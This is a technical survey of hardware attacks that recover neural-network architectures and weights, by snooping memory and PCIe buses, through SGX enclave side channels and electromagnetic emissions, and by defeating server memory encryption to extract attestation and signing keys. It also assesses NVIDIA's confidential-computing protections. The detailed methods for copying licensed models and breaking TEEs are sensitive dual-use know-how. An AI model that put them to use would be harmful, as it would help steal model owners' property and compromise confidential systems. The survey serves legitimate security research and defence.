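An observer can miss most of the traffic and still establish a connection, because one shared address is enough. The most important connections are also the least likely to be hidden by a cache, because a GPU finishes one branch before it starts another, and the first branch's output has usually left the cache by the time the GPU joins them. Hu and colleagues found that reads had to go to external memory more than 98% of the time in layers that add two branches and more than 50% of the time in layers that place them side by side.

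The 2020 version also tested DeepSniffer without any addresses, to simulate an attacker who could only measure electromagnetic signals near the machine. On random networks, the average error rate was 0.06 for simple chains, 0.07 for networks with skip connections and 0.12 for those with the most complex branching. With addresses, the rates were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.10. Addresses therefore help little in identifying layers, and an attacker needs them mainly to find the connections in a branched network.

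DeepSniffer estimates data sizes from ReLU layers, which have to fetch almost all of their input from external memory, so the volume they read is close to the true size. Most of the estimates were very accurate. For ResNet-18, the estimate for the first ReLU layer was 803,008 numbers, and the correct figure is 802,816 (112 × 112 × 64). In the last block, the estimate was 25,280, and the correct figure is 25,088 (7 × 7 × 512).

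An error of less than 1% still prevents the exact factoring that worked on simple accelerators, because the observer no longer knows which whole number to factor. Even the exact number would be ambiguous, since 802,816 is also 224 × 224 × 16 and 56 × 56 × 256. Hu and colleagues assumed a stride of 1, tried common filter widths and picked at random from the combinations that fitted.

### Using the recovered architecture to fool the network

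Hu and colleagues then tested whether such an approximate architecture was useful for a targeted attack, which alters an image slightly so that a classifier gives it one particular wrong label. The victim was a ResNet-18 image classifier. The attacker trains four substitute networks, finds alterations that fool them and submits the altered images to the victim. This step requires access to the victim's inputs and outputs, which the eavesdropping does not.

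They used 100 images from each of ten categories. Success depended heavily on the substitutes:

| Substitute networks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixture of SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family | 43% |
| Architectures recovered by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

The four recovered architectures all had different dimensions from the real ResNet-18, so the order and connections of the layers evidently mattered more than their exact sizes.

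The gap between 25.5% and 75.9% exaggerates what the bus traffic contributed, because an attacker who guessed only that the victim was some kind of ResNet would have reached 43%. The ResNet substitutes were also larger, with 34 to 152 layers, and did not include ResNet-18 itself, although its design is public. An attacker who happened to guess ResNet-18 might have done as well as DeepSniffer, and the experiment did not test this. Bus snooping should help more when the victim's design is secret and unlike any published network, but Hu and colleagues did not attack such a network.

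### A profiler in place of a probe

The measurements came from an NVIDIA K40, a data-centre GPU from 2013. In the 2019 version, Hu and colleagues describe collecting them with nvprof, NVIDIA's profiler for finding out why code is slow. In the 2020 version, they describe using the GPU's performance counters, circuits that count events such as memory reads, "to emulate bus snooping". Neither experiment involved a device on the GPU's memory bus or on PCIe.

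Emulation is a reasonable way to test the inference method, because a profiler and a probe would both measure the amount of data each kernel moves. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker could collect those measurements. A profiler reports separate totals for each kernel, but someone with probes would have to find the start and end of each kernel in the PCIe traffic and align those times with a separate recording of the memory bus, while losing as little data as possible from either.

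The evidence on addresses is particularly weak. The 2019 version implies that the profiler supplied every signal the attack needs, but the 2020 version lists only running times and read and write volumes as coming from the counters. Dependency distances and connections require addresses, so the evidence for recovering branched networks from a real bus is weaker than the evidence for identifying layers.

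Hu and colleagues consider bus snooping practical and cheap. They note that GDDR5's address lines are easier to record than its data lines because they run at a lower frequency. They also cite earlier examples, including HMTT, a system for tracing accesses to ordinary computer memory, and Andrew Huang's 2002 work on Microsoft's Xbox. These examples show that people have recorded memory buses, but not a GPU's memory bus.

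Later accounts sometimes omit this distinction. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes Hu and colleagues as carrying out bus snooping attacks on a GPU's memory and PCIe buses, and reports their result as "75.9% accuracy". That figure is the success rate of the altered images, not the proportion of the architecture that the researchers recovered.

DeepSniffer's statistics also depend on how a program manages memory. The programs that Hu and colleagues tested copied everything to the GPU before starting. With unified memory, the GPU and the host instead share one set of addresses, and the GPU fetches pages of data from the host when it first needs them. *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) showed that unified memory makes the measurements less reliable. A kernel's running time now includes waiting for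 pages and varies from run to run. Some data also goes straight from the host into the GPU's cache, so it never appears as a read from GPU memory.

However, fetching missing pages also creates signals, so a change in memory management may block one set of measurements but provide another. Wang and colleagues measured the delay after each missing page, how long the data took to move and how much was moved. From these measurements, their attack identified the sequence of layers with 95% accuracy for almost all the networks they tested.

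### Recording the PCIe link

Zhu and colleagues started with a customer who owns the hardware but runs somebody else's model on it. The summary of their Black Hat Europe talk, *Hermes Attack* (2020), gives the example of a company that licenses a face-recognition model for perhaps a million dollars a year. The customer has physical access to the machine and would save the next year's fee by copying the model. The model's owner may have encrypted the disk and locked down the operating system, but the model still has to cross PCIe to reach the GPU.

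In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, data crossed the PCIe bus unencrypted. They placed a commercial protocol analyser, which records and decodes PCIe traffic, between the host and the GPU. They tested three consumer graphics cards of different generations: a GeForce GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti.

The recording contained the weights but no description of the network. PCIe packets do not include the type of layer a calculation belongs to, and NVIDIA does not document the format of the commands. To learn what each type of command looked like, Zhu and colleagues moved recognisable data to the GPU and launched test kernels. They then ran known networks, used nvprof to match each kernel to its layer, and stored the results in a database.

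The compiled code of a kernel also has to reach the GPU over PCIe. Convolution and pooling layers use different kernels, and most programs take them from the same NVIDIA libraries. An observer who recognizes a kernel's code in the traffic can therefore look up the type of layer it computes.

### From packets to a working network

To attack an unknown network, the attacker must record it processing a single image, and most of the remaining work is sorting.

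To read host memory, the GPU sends a request and the host replies. Replies to different requests can arrive out of order, and the host may split one reply into several packets. Each reply carries a tag that matches its request, so Zhu and colleagues could join the pieces and put the replies in the order of the requests.

Next they discarded the irrelevant traffic, including many signals for starting up and synchronising the GPU, and kept the commands that copy data to the GPU and those that launch kernels. A small network for reading handwritten digits produced 1,077,756 data packets on the GT 730, of which about 20,000 were useful. Across the experiments, the useful share was 1% to 2%.

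The observer traces the code address in each launch command back to the copy command that put the code there, and uses the code to identify the layer. The launch command also includes settings such as the stride and filter size, and the addresses of the kernel's inputs and outputs. Where one kernel's output is another's input, the two layers connect. On PCIe the observer can read these links in the commands, whereas DeepSniffer has to infer them from memory reads and writes.

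To find the weights, Zhu and colleagues traced each kernel launch back to the copy command that had supplied its data. The software often duplicated the weights inside GPU memory before using them, so the observer had to trace the duplicate to the original. The software also reused addresses, so the observer had to work out which data an address held when a kernel used it.

The copy commands for very large blocks of weights did not include a size, so Zhu and colleagues calculated it from the layer's dimensions, which they had already recovered.

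### Identical accuracy on small networks

They tried the method on three networks that classify small images. The ranges in the table cover the three graphics cards.

| | Digit reader (MNIST) | VGG-16 for small images | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 60 | 72 |
| Weights and biases | 544,522 | 15,001,418 | 274,442 |
| Reply packets recorded | 1.1–3.0 million | 2.6–4.3 million | 1.0–2.7 million |
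| Kernel launches and on-GPU copies | 139–216 | 628–903 | 886–1,011 |
| Reconstruction time | 5–11 minutes | 11–17 minutes | 6–10 minutes |
| Accuracy of the original | 98.25% | 93.59% | 91.45% |
| Accuracy of the copy | 98.25% | 93.59% | 91.45% |

Each accuracy figure comes from 10,000 test images, and the copies matched the originals on all three cards. The reconstructed architectures differed from the originals in two harmless ways. They lacked dropout layers, which randomly discard some results during training and do nothing afterwards. They also listed functions such as ReLU as separate layers, where the original code treated them as settings of another layer.

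The reconstruction times do not include the preparation. Zhu and colleagues first had to reverse-engineer the commands, and details such as the position of the stride within a launch command differed between cards. New hardware or a new framework would require updating the database. The researchers expected the approach to work on other processors, such as smartphone NPUs, but did not test any.

The analyser's memory was a more immediate limit. It had 8 GB, 4 GB for each direction. A VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes up about 500 MB, but loading and running it sent slightly more than 4 GB to the GPU because the traffic also included commands and packet information. Zhu and colleagues suggested using an analyser with 64 GB, or recording the network in overlapping parts over several runs. Llama-3-70B's weights are about 280 times the size of that VGG-16, so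 recording capacity matters far more for current language models.

Newer work suggests that the attack also depends on the layout of GPU memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes rearranging that layout as a defence, Hermes assumes that a model's weights occupy large continuous stretches of memory and that the host sends the layers in order. Zhu and colleagues did use continuity in memory to decide which packets belonged together, though they allowed for some gaps. The order of the layers seems less important to their method, because the launch commands show which weights each layer uses.

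### Why only one of them recovered the weights

On the machines that Zhu and colleagues tested, the host sent the weights across PCIe as plain numbers, which the researchers recorded. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could see addresses but not data, and who therefore could not read the weights. That limit comes from their choice of attacker and doesn't mean that a memory bus carries less information than PCIe.

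Timing matters more on PCIe than on the GPU's memory bus, because the weights cross PCIe when the model loads and may then stay in GPU memory for weeks. A person who connects an analyser during that time needs the model to load again, which the machine's owner can arrange by restarting the machine. An observer on the memory bus would not have to wait for a restart, because the GPU keeps rereading the weights.

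Hermes depends on readable packets, so it fails if the host and GPU encrypt the link, as NVIDIA's confidential mode now does for model data. DeepSniffer does not need to read the data.

### Physical measurements since then

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used a physical probe to record the GDDR or HBM traffic of a GPU running a neural network. DeepSniffer's method therefore remains untested on the signals it was designed for. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to record modern memory traffic, but from the DDR5 modules of a server's CPU.

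GDDR chips are soldered to the board, which leaves no slot for an interposer, and HBM is even harder to reach. The unpublished address mapping is less of an obstacle than it was. *GPUHammer* (2025) introduced an attack that flips bits in the GDDR6 memory of NVIDIA GPUs by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. The attack required knowing which addresses share a row, and the researchers worked this out with software alone. Someone who managed to record the bus with a probe could use a similar map to help interpret the recording.

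An attacker may not need to record the memory bus to read the contents of HBM. *CloakLM* describes an earlier attack, TunnelS, which copies the weights and activations currently in GPU memory out over PCIe, for instance with a modified driver. Because TunnelS reads the memory through the GPU's own connections, it does not show that anyone can tap the wires inside the package.

Most of the newer physical attacks on GPUs measure electromagnetic signals. Current flowing through a chip produces a faint field that changes with the numbers the chip is processing. *BarraCUDA* (2023) used a probe near the chip to extract weights, including those of convolutional and fully connected layers, from GPUs made for small devices. A GPU can't compute a whole convolution at once, so it builds up each result in steps, and the attacker can analyse these smaller calculations.

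According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, that attacker has to know the architecture beforehand. DeepSniffer recovers the architecture, so the two approaches could in principle complement each other. The survey also lists two attacks from 2022 that infer architecture without probing a bus. Liang and colleagues inferred it from a GPU's emissions, picked up from several metres away. Maia and colleagues inferred it from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, with an accuracy of up to 96.8%.

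A GPU runs many threads at once, so their emissions overlap. *Kraken* (2026) models the combined signal of all 32 threads that a GPU runs as a group, whereas earlier work analysed one thread at a time. Like BarraCUDA, it recovers weights from the emissions of the calculations themselves, so encrypting the memory bus or PCIe would not stop the attack.

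## What does encryption hide in a GPU server, and what stays visible?

Zhu and colleagues could copy whole networks because the weights crossed PCIe unencrypted. NVIDIA designed its confidential mode to stop this kind of eavesdropping. It introduced the mode in 2023 on the H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, and extended it to the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. The mode joins a GPU to a confidential VM on the host's CPU. Encryption covers only part of the data's route. Inside the GPU, the design relies instead on access controls and the difficulty of probing a sealed package.

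### From the confidential VM to the GPU

The data starts in the VM's private memory, which the CPU encrypts and other devices, including the GPU, cannot read. The VM and the GPU therefore exchange data through a staging buffer, a region of ordinary host memory that both can access. The host's operating system can also read this buffer.

To send data to the GPU, the driver inside the VM encrypts it and places the ciphertext in the staging buffer. The GPU's copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks it, decrypts it and writes it to a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. Results return through the same steps in reverse, ending with the driver decrypting them. While a B200 sent 8.25 GiB to the host, Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, each handling about 517 KB, the size of the staging buffer.

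The PCIe encryption uses AES-GCM, which adds a tag to each message, computed from the ciphertext and the key. If anyone alters the message, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the sender and receiver also keep matching counters, which feed into the encryption of each message. The same data sent twice therefore produces two different ciphertexts, and replaying an old message fails because the receiver's counter has advanced. When the CPU encrypts host memory, however, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which someone with an interposer can exploit.

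The driver and the GPU first agree on a shared secret. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The copy engines use 32 of them, with separate keys for each engine, for each direction, and for user programs and the driver.

The customer should also check the GPU's attestation report, which reveals a counterfeit GPU, altered firmware or a GPU in debugging mode. Debugging mode turns the performance counters back on, which confidential mode normally disables because they could reveal what a program is doing. Hu and colleagues used these counters to emulate bus snooping for DeepSniffer.

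A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected memory and most of the control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to configure the chip. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University tried to read all 4.2 million register positions on an H100 from the host. With confidential mode off, about 8% returned a nonzero value. With it on, only 1,042 did. NVIDIA does not document what most of its registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why those 1,042 remain readable.

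*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a more direct design that Blackwell hardware also supports. The hardware at each end encrypts the PCIe link itself, so the GPU can read the VM's private memory without a staging buffer. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. Linux gained initial support later, in early 2026, but the B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested that June still used staging buffers.

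### Traffic between GPUs

When several GPUs share a large model, they pass activations to one another over NVLink. In 2023 Nertney described encrypted NVLink transfers for the H100. However, Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode that NVIDIA later released for Hopper, does not encrypt NVLink, and NVIDIA gives performance as the reason. This mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single VM, which keeps other tenants off the links. Someone who tapped the links or a switch could still read the activations.

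Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed, according to a reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The feature was not yet available in August 2025, when NVIDIA's software allowed only one B200 per confidential VM. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with encrypted NVLink.

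### Is GPU memory encrypted?

Recent sources disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, states that the mode encrypts CPU memory, PCIe and NVLink but leaves the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted.

In NVIDIA's account of the H100, Nertney writes that the HBM "is not encrypted", because NVIDIA considers memory inside the package secure against common physical tools such as interposers.

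Among Blackwell GPUs, memory encryption appears to depend on the product. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts its traffic with external memory chips. The entry for the B200 is almost identical but lacks this statement. This matches the hardware, since the RTX PRO 6000 has GDDR memory on the circuit board and the B200 has HBM inside the package. The B200's HBM is probably unencrypted, though NVIDIA does not say so outright.

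Asad and Grunseid's statement is weak evidence against it. They measured speed and assumed the system was secure. Their list of what confidential mode encrypts includes PCIe copies, commands and NVLink traffic, but not HBM.

| GPU | PCIe | NVLink | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | HBM, unencrypted |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted, through staging buffers; hardware for direct link encryption | Encrypted in the 2026 multi-GPU software | HBM, probably unencrypted |
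| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Not applicable, with one GPU per VM | GDDR, encrypted |

Vera Rubin is harder to classify. NVIDIA promises on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page to protect the memory of all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. That protection could be encryption or access controls like those on the H100.

The host cannot read data in unencrypted HBM, because the firewall blocks access and the copy engine encrypts whatever leaves the protected region. The GPU also erases its memory when it resets, before another customer can use it. Encrypting HBM would mainly help against someone probing the wires inside the package. It would do little against a flaw in the firewall, because the GPU would decrypt the data for any program that got permission to read it. NVIDIA says the H100 is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

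The RTX PRO 6000's encryption prevents someone who taps the board from reading the weights. It probably does not hide the addresses, since ordinary memory chips need addresses they can use. Someone who managed to record the memory bus might therefore still collect the kind of measurements that DeepSniffer uses.

### What an observer can still measure

The operator can see when each encrypted block enters or leaves the staging buffer. The operator can also see how much data each block holds, because AES-GCM does not change the data's length. When a model loads, the total volume transferred gives a good estimate of its size. During use, the copies show when the GPU is receiving inputs and returning results. If the serving software moves part of the KV cache to host memory, the operator can see the volume and timing of those transfers too.

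This is much less than the attacks on network architecture require, because they depend on traffic between the accelerator and its own memory. On an H100 or B200, nearly all of that traffic stays inside the package.

The addresses an interposer captures on the host's memory bus reveal something about the programs in the VM, including the software that prepares requests, but they do not show the GPU reading its weights. Nertney's white paper lists protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among NVIDIA's goals. For DDR, NVIDIA has to rely on the CPU's encryption, but Intel and AMD treat this kind of attack as out of scope.

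An observer can also store the ciphertext and try to break it later. NVIDIA warns about this in its release notes for Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where the customer can replace the encryption keys only by shutting down the VM and starting it again. NVIDIA also lists key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell. Using a key for longer gives an attacker more ciphertext to analyze, but NVIDIA does not describe a practical way to break the encryption.

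### Testing NVIDIA's confidential mode

The IBM and Ohio State researchers presented *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference. They investigated whether everything that passes between the VM and the GPU is protected. Their server had AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs, but they tested only one GPU because the server's software could not attach more than one to a confidential VM. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and inspected the shared memory from the host, as a hostile operator could.

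They found six types of traffic:

| Traffic | What the host can see | What the host might be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the processor that manages the GPU | Message headers and positions in the queue | The order of commands, or whether the GPU receives them |
| The driver's own memory transfers | How long each takes, which hints at its size | No problem found |
| Reports of memory faults | When a new fault occurs | No problem found |
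| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Queue data and completion signals from the setup channel | The queue, although the GPU rejects altered commands |
| Erasing of freed GPU memory | The erase commands and completion signals | The completion signals |
| CUDA programs, including neural networks | Unknown | Unknown |

The most detailed finding, on the first row, is that the driver encrypts the contents of the commands it queues in shared memory but leaves their headers in plaintext. Each header includes a sequence number and the number of slots the command takes up. The researchers write that an attacker can infer the type of a command that takes up more than one slot "with high accuracy", but they give no figure.

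The queue also has plaintext markers that show which command to read next and where to write a new one. A hostile host might change these to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers present this as a partial weakness and do not report using it to corrupt a program.

For the second row, they timed 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of a VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it was the fixed overhead of sending a command. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but probably couldn't determine an exact size. The timed transfers were the driver's housekeeping. The copy engines carry most of a user's data separately.

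The driver signs the erase commands without encrypting them, so the host cannot change a command but can see when the GPU is clearing memory. The security processor that handles these commands can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt its replies, so its completion signals are also visible. Nertney had written that encrypting command buffers, synchronisation signals and error data prevents side-channel attacks on users' data. The study found that NVIDIA protects most, but not all, of this information.

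The last row matters most for a neural network, because it covers the weights, the inputs, and each kernel's code and launch settings. NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the CUDA software that handles this data. The researchers saw the software obtain encryption keys but could not follow what it did with them, so they could only suggest how it ought to protect each kind of data.

Asad and Grunseid partly fill this gap by counting decryption calls, which shows that large copies from a B200 to the host are encrypted. They also say that kernel launches pass through an encrypted channel, which would explain the extra delay they measured for each launch. They did not inspect the messages, so it remains unclear whether an operator could count the kernels or tell them apart.

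None of the tests recovered a weight, a prompt or a network's architecture. The exposed data describes how the driver manages the GPU, and no one has yet shown that it reveals anything about the model. The researchers disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's security team, and the paper does not mention a reply. Newer drivers create an extra key for the erase channel. The key is not used yet, but the researchers suggest NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the channel's commands.

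### Recovering weights from an enclave

A hostile operating system can learn much more when the network runs on the CPU. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovered weights from a network inside an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. The attack needs no physical access. It assumes that the attacker fully controls the host's software, knows the code and the architecture, and can choose the network's inputs.

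The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, but the operating system still manages that memory in 4 KB pages and can interrupt the enclave at any time. Spielman and colleagues used a tool called SGX-Step to interrupt it after every instruction and check which page it had just used. The resulting trace recorded the sequence of pages and the number of instructions the enclave ran on each, but none of the enclave's data.

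The leak comes from each neuron's activation function. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a bias and passes the sum to this function. Many activation functions use the exponential, and the standard code for calculating it takes shortcuts for extreme numbers. In the SGX library, the code stops after 17 instructions if the sum is above about 88.72, which is too large to process, and after 18 if it is below about −103.97. Sums between these limits take more instructions, so the instruction count shows which range the hidden sum falls in.

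The attacker sets the other inputs to fixed values and varies one until the count changes. At that point, the sum must equal the known threshold. Take a neuron with one input x, a weight w and a bias b, both unknown. Suppose the code hits the upper threshold at x = 441.1 and the lower one at x = −522.35. Then:

- 441.1w + b = 88.72
- −522.35w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 963.45w = 192.69, so w = 0.2 and b = 0.5. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns and needs 12 such equations.

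Hua and colleagues' attack on accelerators that skip zeros relied on a threshold of zero, so it could recover each weight only as a multiple of the bias. The exponential's thresholds are known nonzero numbers, so an attacker can use them to recover the actual values.

The main test used a small network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, with 1,100 weights and 100 biases. Each search halves the remaining range with each query to the network. About 20 queries per parameter brought the average error below 1%, or 24,000 queries for the layer, plus some to find suitable starting values. The full search took 55 queries per parameter, or 66,000 for the layer. A few values remained much less accurate than the average, with errors of up to about 15%.

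Spielman and colleagues compare this with an earlier method that trains a copy on a model's answers and needs around 100 queries per parameter. Their attack does not require access to the answers.

Deeper layers are harder to attack. Spielman and colleagues also tested a network that multiplies two numbers, with four neurons in its first layer and eight in its second. They recovered the first layer but could not solve the equations for one neuron in the second. They found 35 threshold points for that neuron, far more than its five unknowns required, but could not tell whether the sums were positive or negative. They couldn't push the second layer's sums far enough to reach the extreme thresholds because the first layer used the sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

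The attack also depends on the software. It uses very large inputs, so a program that rescales its inputs first would block the fast search. Some libraries calculate exponentials with instructions that follow the same path for every number. In the versions that Spielman and colleagues examined, PyTorch's sigmoid function leaked, but its softmax function did not on processors that supported the required instructions. They found no leak in the TensorFlow functions they checked for ordinary CPUs. The test networks used a version of TensorFlow for small devices, which is easier to fit into an enclave.

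Other researchers have shown that a hostile host can also step through confidential VMs on Intel TDX and AMD SEV one instruction at a time. Spielman and colleagues argue that their method could work on these VMs, but they did not test it there, nor did they test it on convolutional networks or transformers. In a confidential GPU server, most of a large model's activation functions run on the GPU, where the host cannot use the CPU's page tables and interrupts to follow them. A small network that runs on the CPU inside the confidential VM would be a more likely target.

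## How can a device on the memory bus defeat the encryption?

The attacks below exploited two weaknesses in how servers apply AES, the cipher that CPUs use to encrypt a confidential VM's memory, without breaking AES itself. Identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext, so an observer who only records traffic can recognise a repeated value. The CPU also cannot check that the ciphertext it reads back is the latest version, so a device that alters traffic can make the CPU accept old data.

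### Recognising values without the key

AES encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the general formula for current server processors. For a block at address a, the CPU first calculates a mask m from the address. It then turns the value v into the ciphertext c:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

Here P is the encryption function with its secret key, and ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The mask makes the same value encrypt differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that writing the same value to the same address again gives the same ciphertext.

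Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at one address, where "no" encrypts to 7F3A and "yes" to C218 (real ciphertexts are much longer). An observer without the key records five writes: 7F3A, 7F3A, C218, 7F3A, C218. The first two answers must be the same and the third must be different. If the observer also knows that the program always starts with "no", they can read the whole sequence as no, no, yes, no, yes. They can also read any later answers written to that address until the key changes.

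A dictionary is practical only when few values are possible, so a model's weights are a poor target. Even if each weight takes only half a byte, a 16-byte block holds 32 weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list. Cryptographic code is a better target because it often uses a secret to choose numbers from a small table.

### Why servers gave up stronger encryption

Intel's first SGX processors, made for PCs, did not have these weaknesses. Lee and colleagues describe how the processors stored an authentication tag with each block of protected memory, along with a tree of version numbers whose top level stayed inside the CPU. An old copy of a block failed the check because its version number was out of date. The guarantee that memory returns the latest value written is called freshness.

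The tags and version numbers take up memory, and checking them slows each access. On the processors Lee and colleagues studied, SGX reserved 128 MB, of which programs could use 93.5 MB. A program that needed more had to keep swapping encrypted pages in and out.

Cloud customers wanted to protect whole virtual machines. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Yuan and colleagues add that processors need to read blocks in any order, which is faster when each block can be decrypted independently.

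Intel also had to make SGX work on servers with several CPUs. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), first published in 2021, explains how separately manufactured CPUs register as one platform and protect the memory traffic between them. In a later statement, Intel (2025) cites the 2021 publication as its original warning about physical attacks. It describes the server encryption as offering "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against them.

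Newer Intel processors offer an intermediate option, a mode that stores a 28-bit integrity value for each cache line, the 64-byte unit in which the CPU moves data (Intel, 2026). If someone changes the ciphertext at random, the chance that the value still matches should be about 1 in 268 million. But the mode does not restore freshness, because an old line still matches its old integrity value.

### Five attacks in six years

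Researchers have published five main attacks with devices on the memory bus of a protected machine.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | What the researchers obtained | Control of the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chip attack (2020) | DDR4, in a PC | Reads addresses | Words from documents and emails | Administrator rights and a modified SGX driver | $170,000 for an analyser, or from $6,500 a month to rent one |
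| WireTap (2025) | DDR4, in servers | Reads ciphertext | SGX attestation keys | Operating system | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4, in servers | Redirects accesses | Read and write access to SGX memory | Operating system | Under €50 for the interposer |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5, in servers | Reads ciphertext | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM | Operating system kernel | Under $1,000 |
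| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5, in servers | Discards writes | Access to protected memory and forged measurements on Intel TDX | Hypervisor, operating system and BIOS | $159 in parts |

The hypervisor is the host software that runs virtual machines. The BIOS is the firmware that sets up the hardware when the machine starts.

### Reading words from addresses

The 2020 attack by Lee and colleagues targeted a desktop processor with the older, stronger encryption scheme. It used only the addresses, which were unencrypted, and did not defeat the encryption.

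One target was Hunspell, a spell checker running inside an SGX enclave. Hunspell looks up a word by following a chain of dictionary entries, each stored at its own address. Lee and colleagues ran the same program with the same public dictionary beforehand and listed the addresses that each word used. They then searched the recorded trace for those addresses. The other target was Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory for quick lookup. Lee and colleagues used it to look up words from emails.

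Caches hid many of the lookups. The basic attack recovered 44% of a test document of 10,000 random words. The researchers then changed the SGX driver so that the sensitive pages shared a small part of the cache and kept pushing one another out. More reads reached the bus, and recovery rose to 96%. For Memcached, it rose from 34% to 82%.

Ordinary prose was harder to recover because common words stayed in the cache. With the modified driver alone, the attack recovered at most 21% of *The Wizard of Oz*. When Lee and colleagues also used another processor core to fill the relevant part of the cache with other data, they recovered 85%. The combined techniques slowed Hunspell by up to 36%.

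The results for Hunspell are somewhat optimistic. The software produced several possible reconstructions, and the researchers scored the one closest to the real document. An actual attacker would not have the document to compare against. The researchers also changed words missing from the dictionary to similar words that were in it. Because they had limited access to the analyser, they ran each physical experiment only once.

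The attack depends on a program choosing addresses according to secret data. Most neural networks read their weights in a fixed order whatever the input, so the addresses mainly reveal the architecture. A language model, however, begins by looking up each token in a large table, and the row it reads identifies the token. If such a model ran on the CPU inside an enclave, an observer might be able to recover parts of a prompt this way. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and GPU servers normally do the lookup on the GPU.

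### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap and Battering RAM both appeared in autumn 2025 and targeted servers with the newer, deterministic encryption. They used it in different ways.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads memory traffic. Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that it extracts cryptographic keys from DDR4 traffic. The researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts and used it to recover an SGX attestation key.

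Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory accesses. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which is known as aliasing. Software can then reach an enclave's data through an address it is allowed to access. Intel confirms that the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory.

Some of the same researchers had created aliases in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. A processor can check for aliases when it starts, but Battering RAM can evade this check because its interposer can behave normally at startup and begin redirecting accesses later. According to KU Leuven, the interposer costs less than 50 euros.

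In a statement, Intel recommends its integrity mode as extra protection against aliasing. Intel also mentions there that Fortanix, a security company, had privately described a possible attack in which an interposer replays old data. DDRop used stale data in a similar way a year later.

### TEE.fail and the attestation key

TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory current servers use. The attack is also passive, and it worked on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as well as SGX.

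Chuang and colleagues explain how a dictionary can reveal a signing key. To sign a message, a program picks a secret one-time number k and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. The code processes k a few bits at a time and fetches one entry from a table of precomputed points for each group of bits. If each group has four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k needs 64 lookups. The researchers made a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries and matched each fetched entry against it. Each match revealed the next few bits of k.

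Knowing k for one signature is enough to calculate the private key d. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that they attacked on AMD, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If z is the fingerprint of the signed message and n is a public constant, then:

d = (s·k − z)/r, modulo n

"Modulo n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. With the toy numbers r = 3, s = 20, z = 10, n = 23 and k = 5, the right-hand side is (100 − 10)/3 = 30. Dividing 30 by 23 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the private key. On Intel, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a single signing operation.

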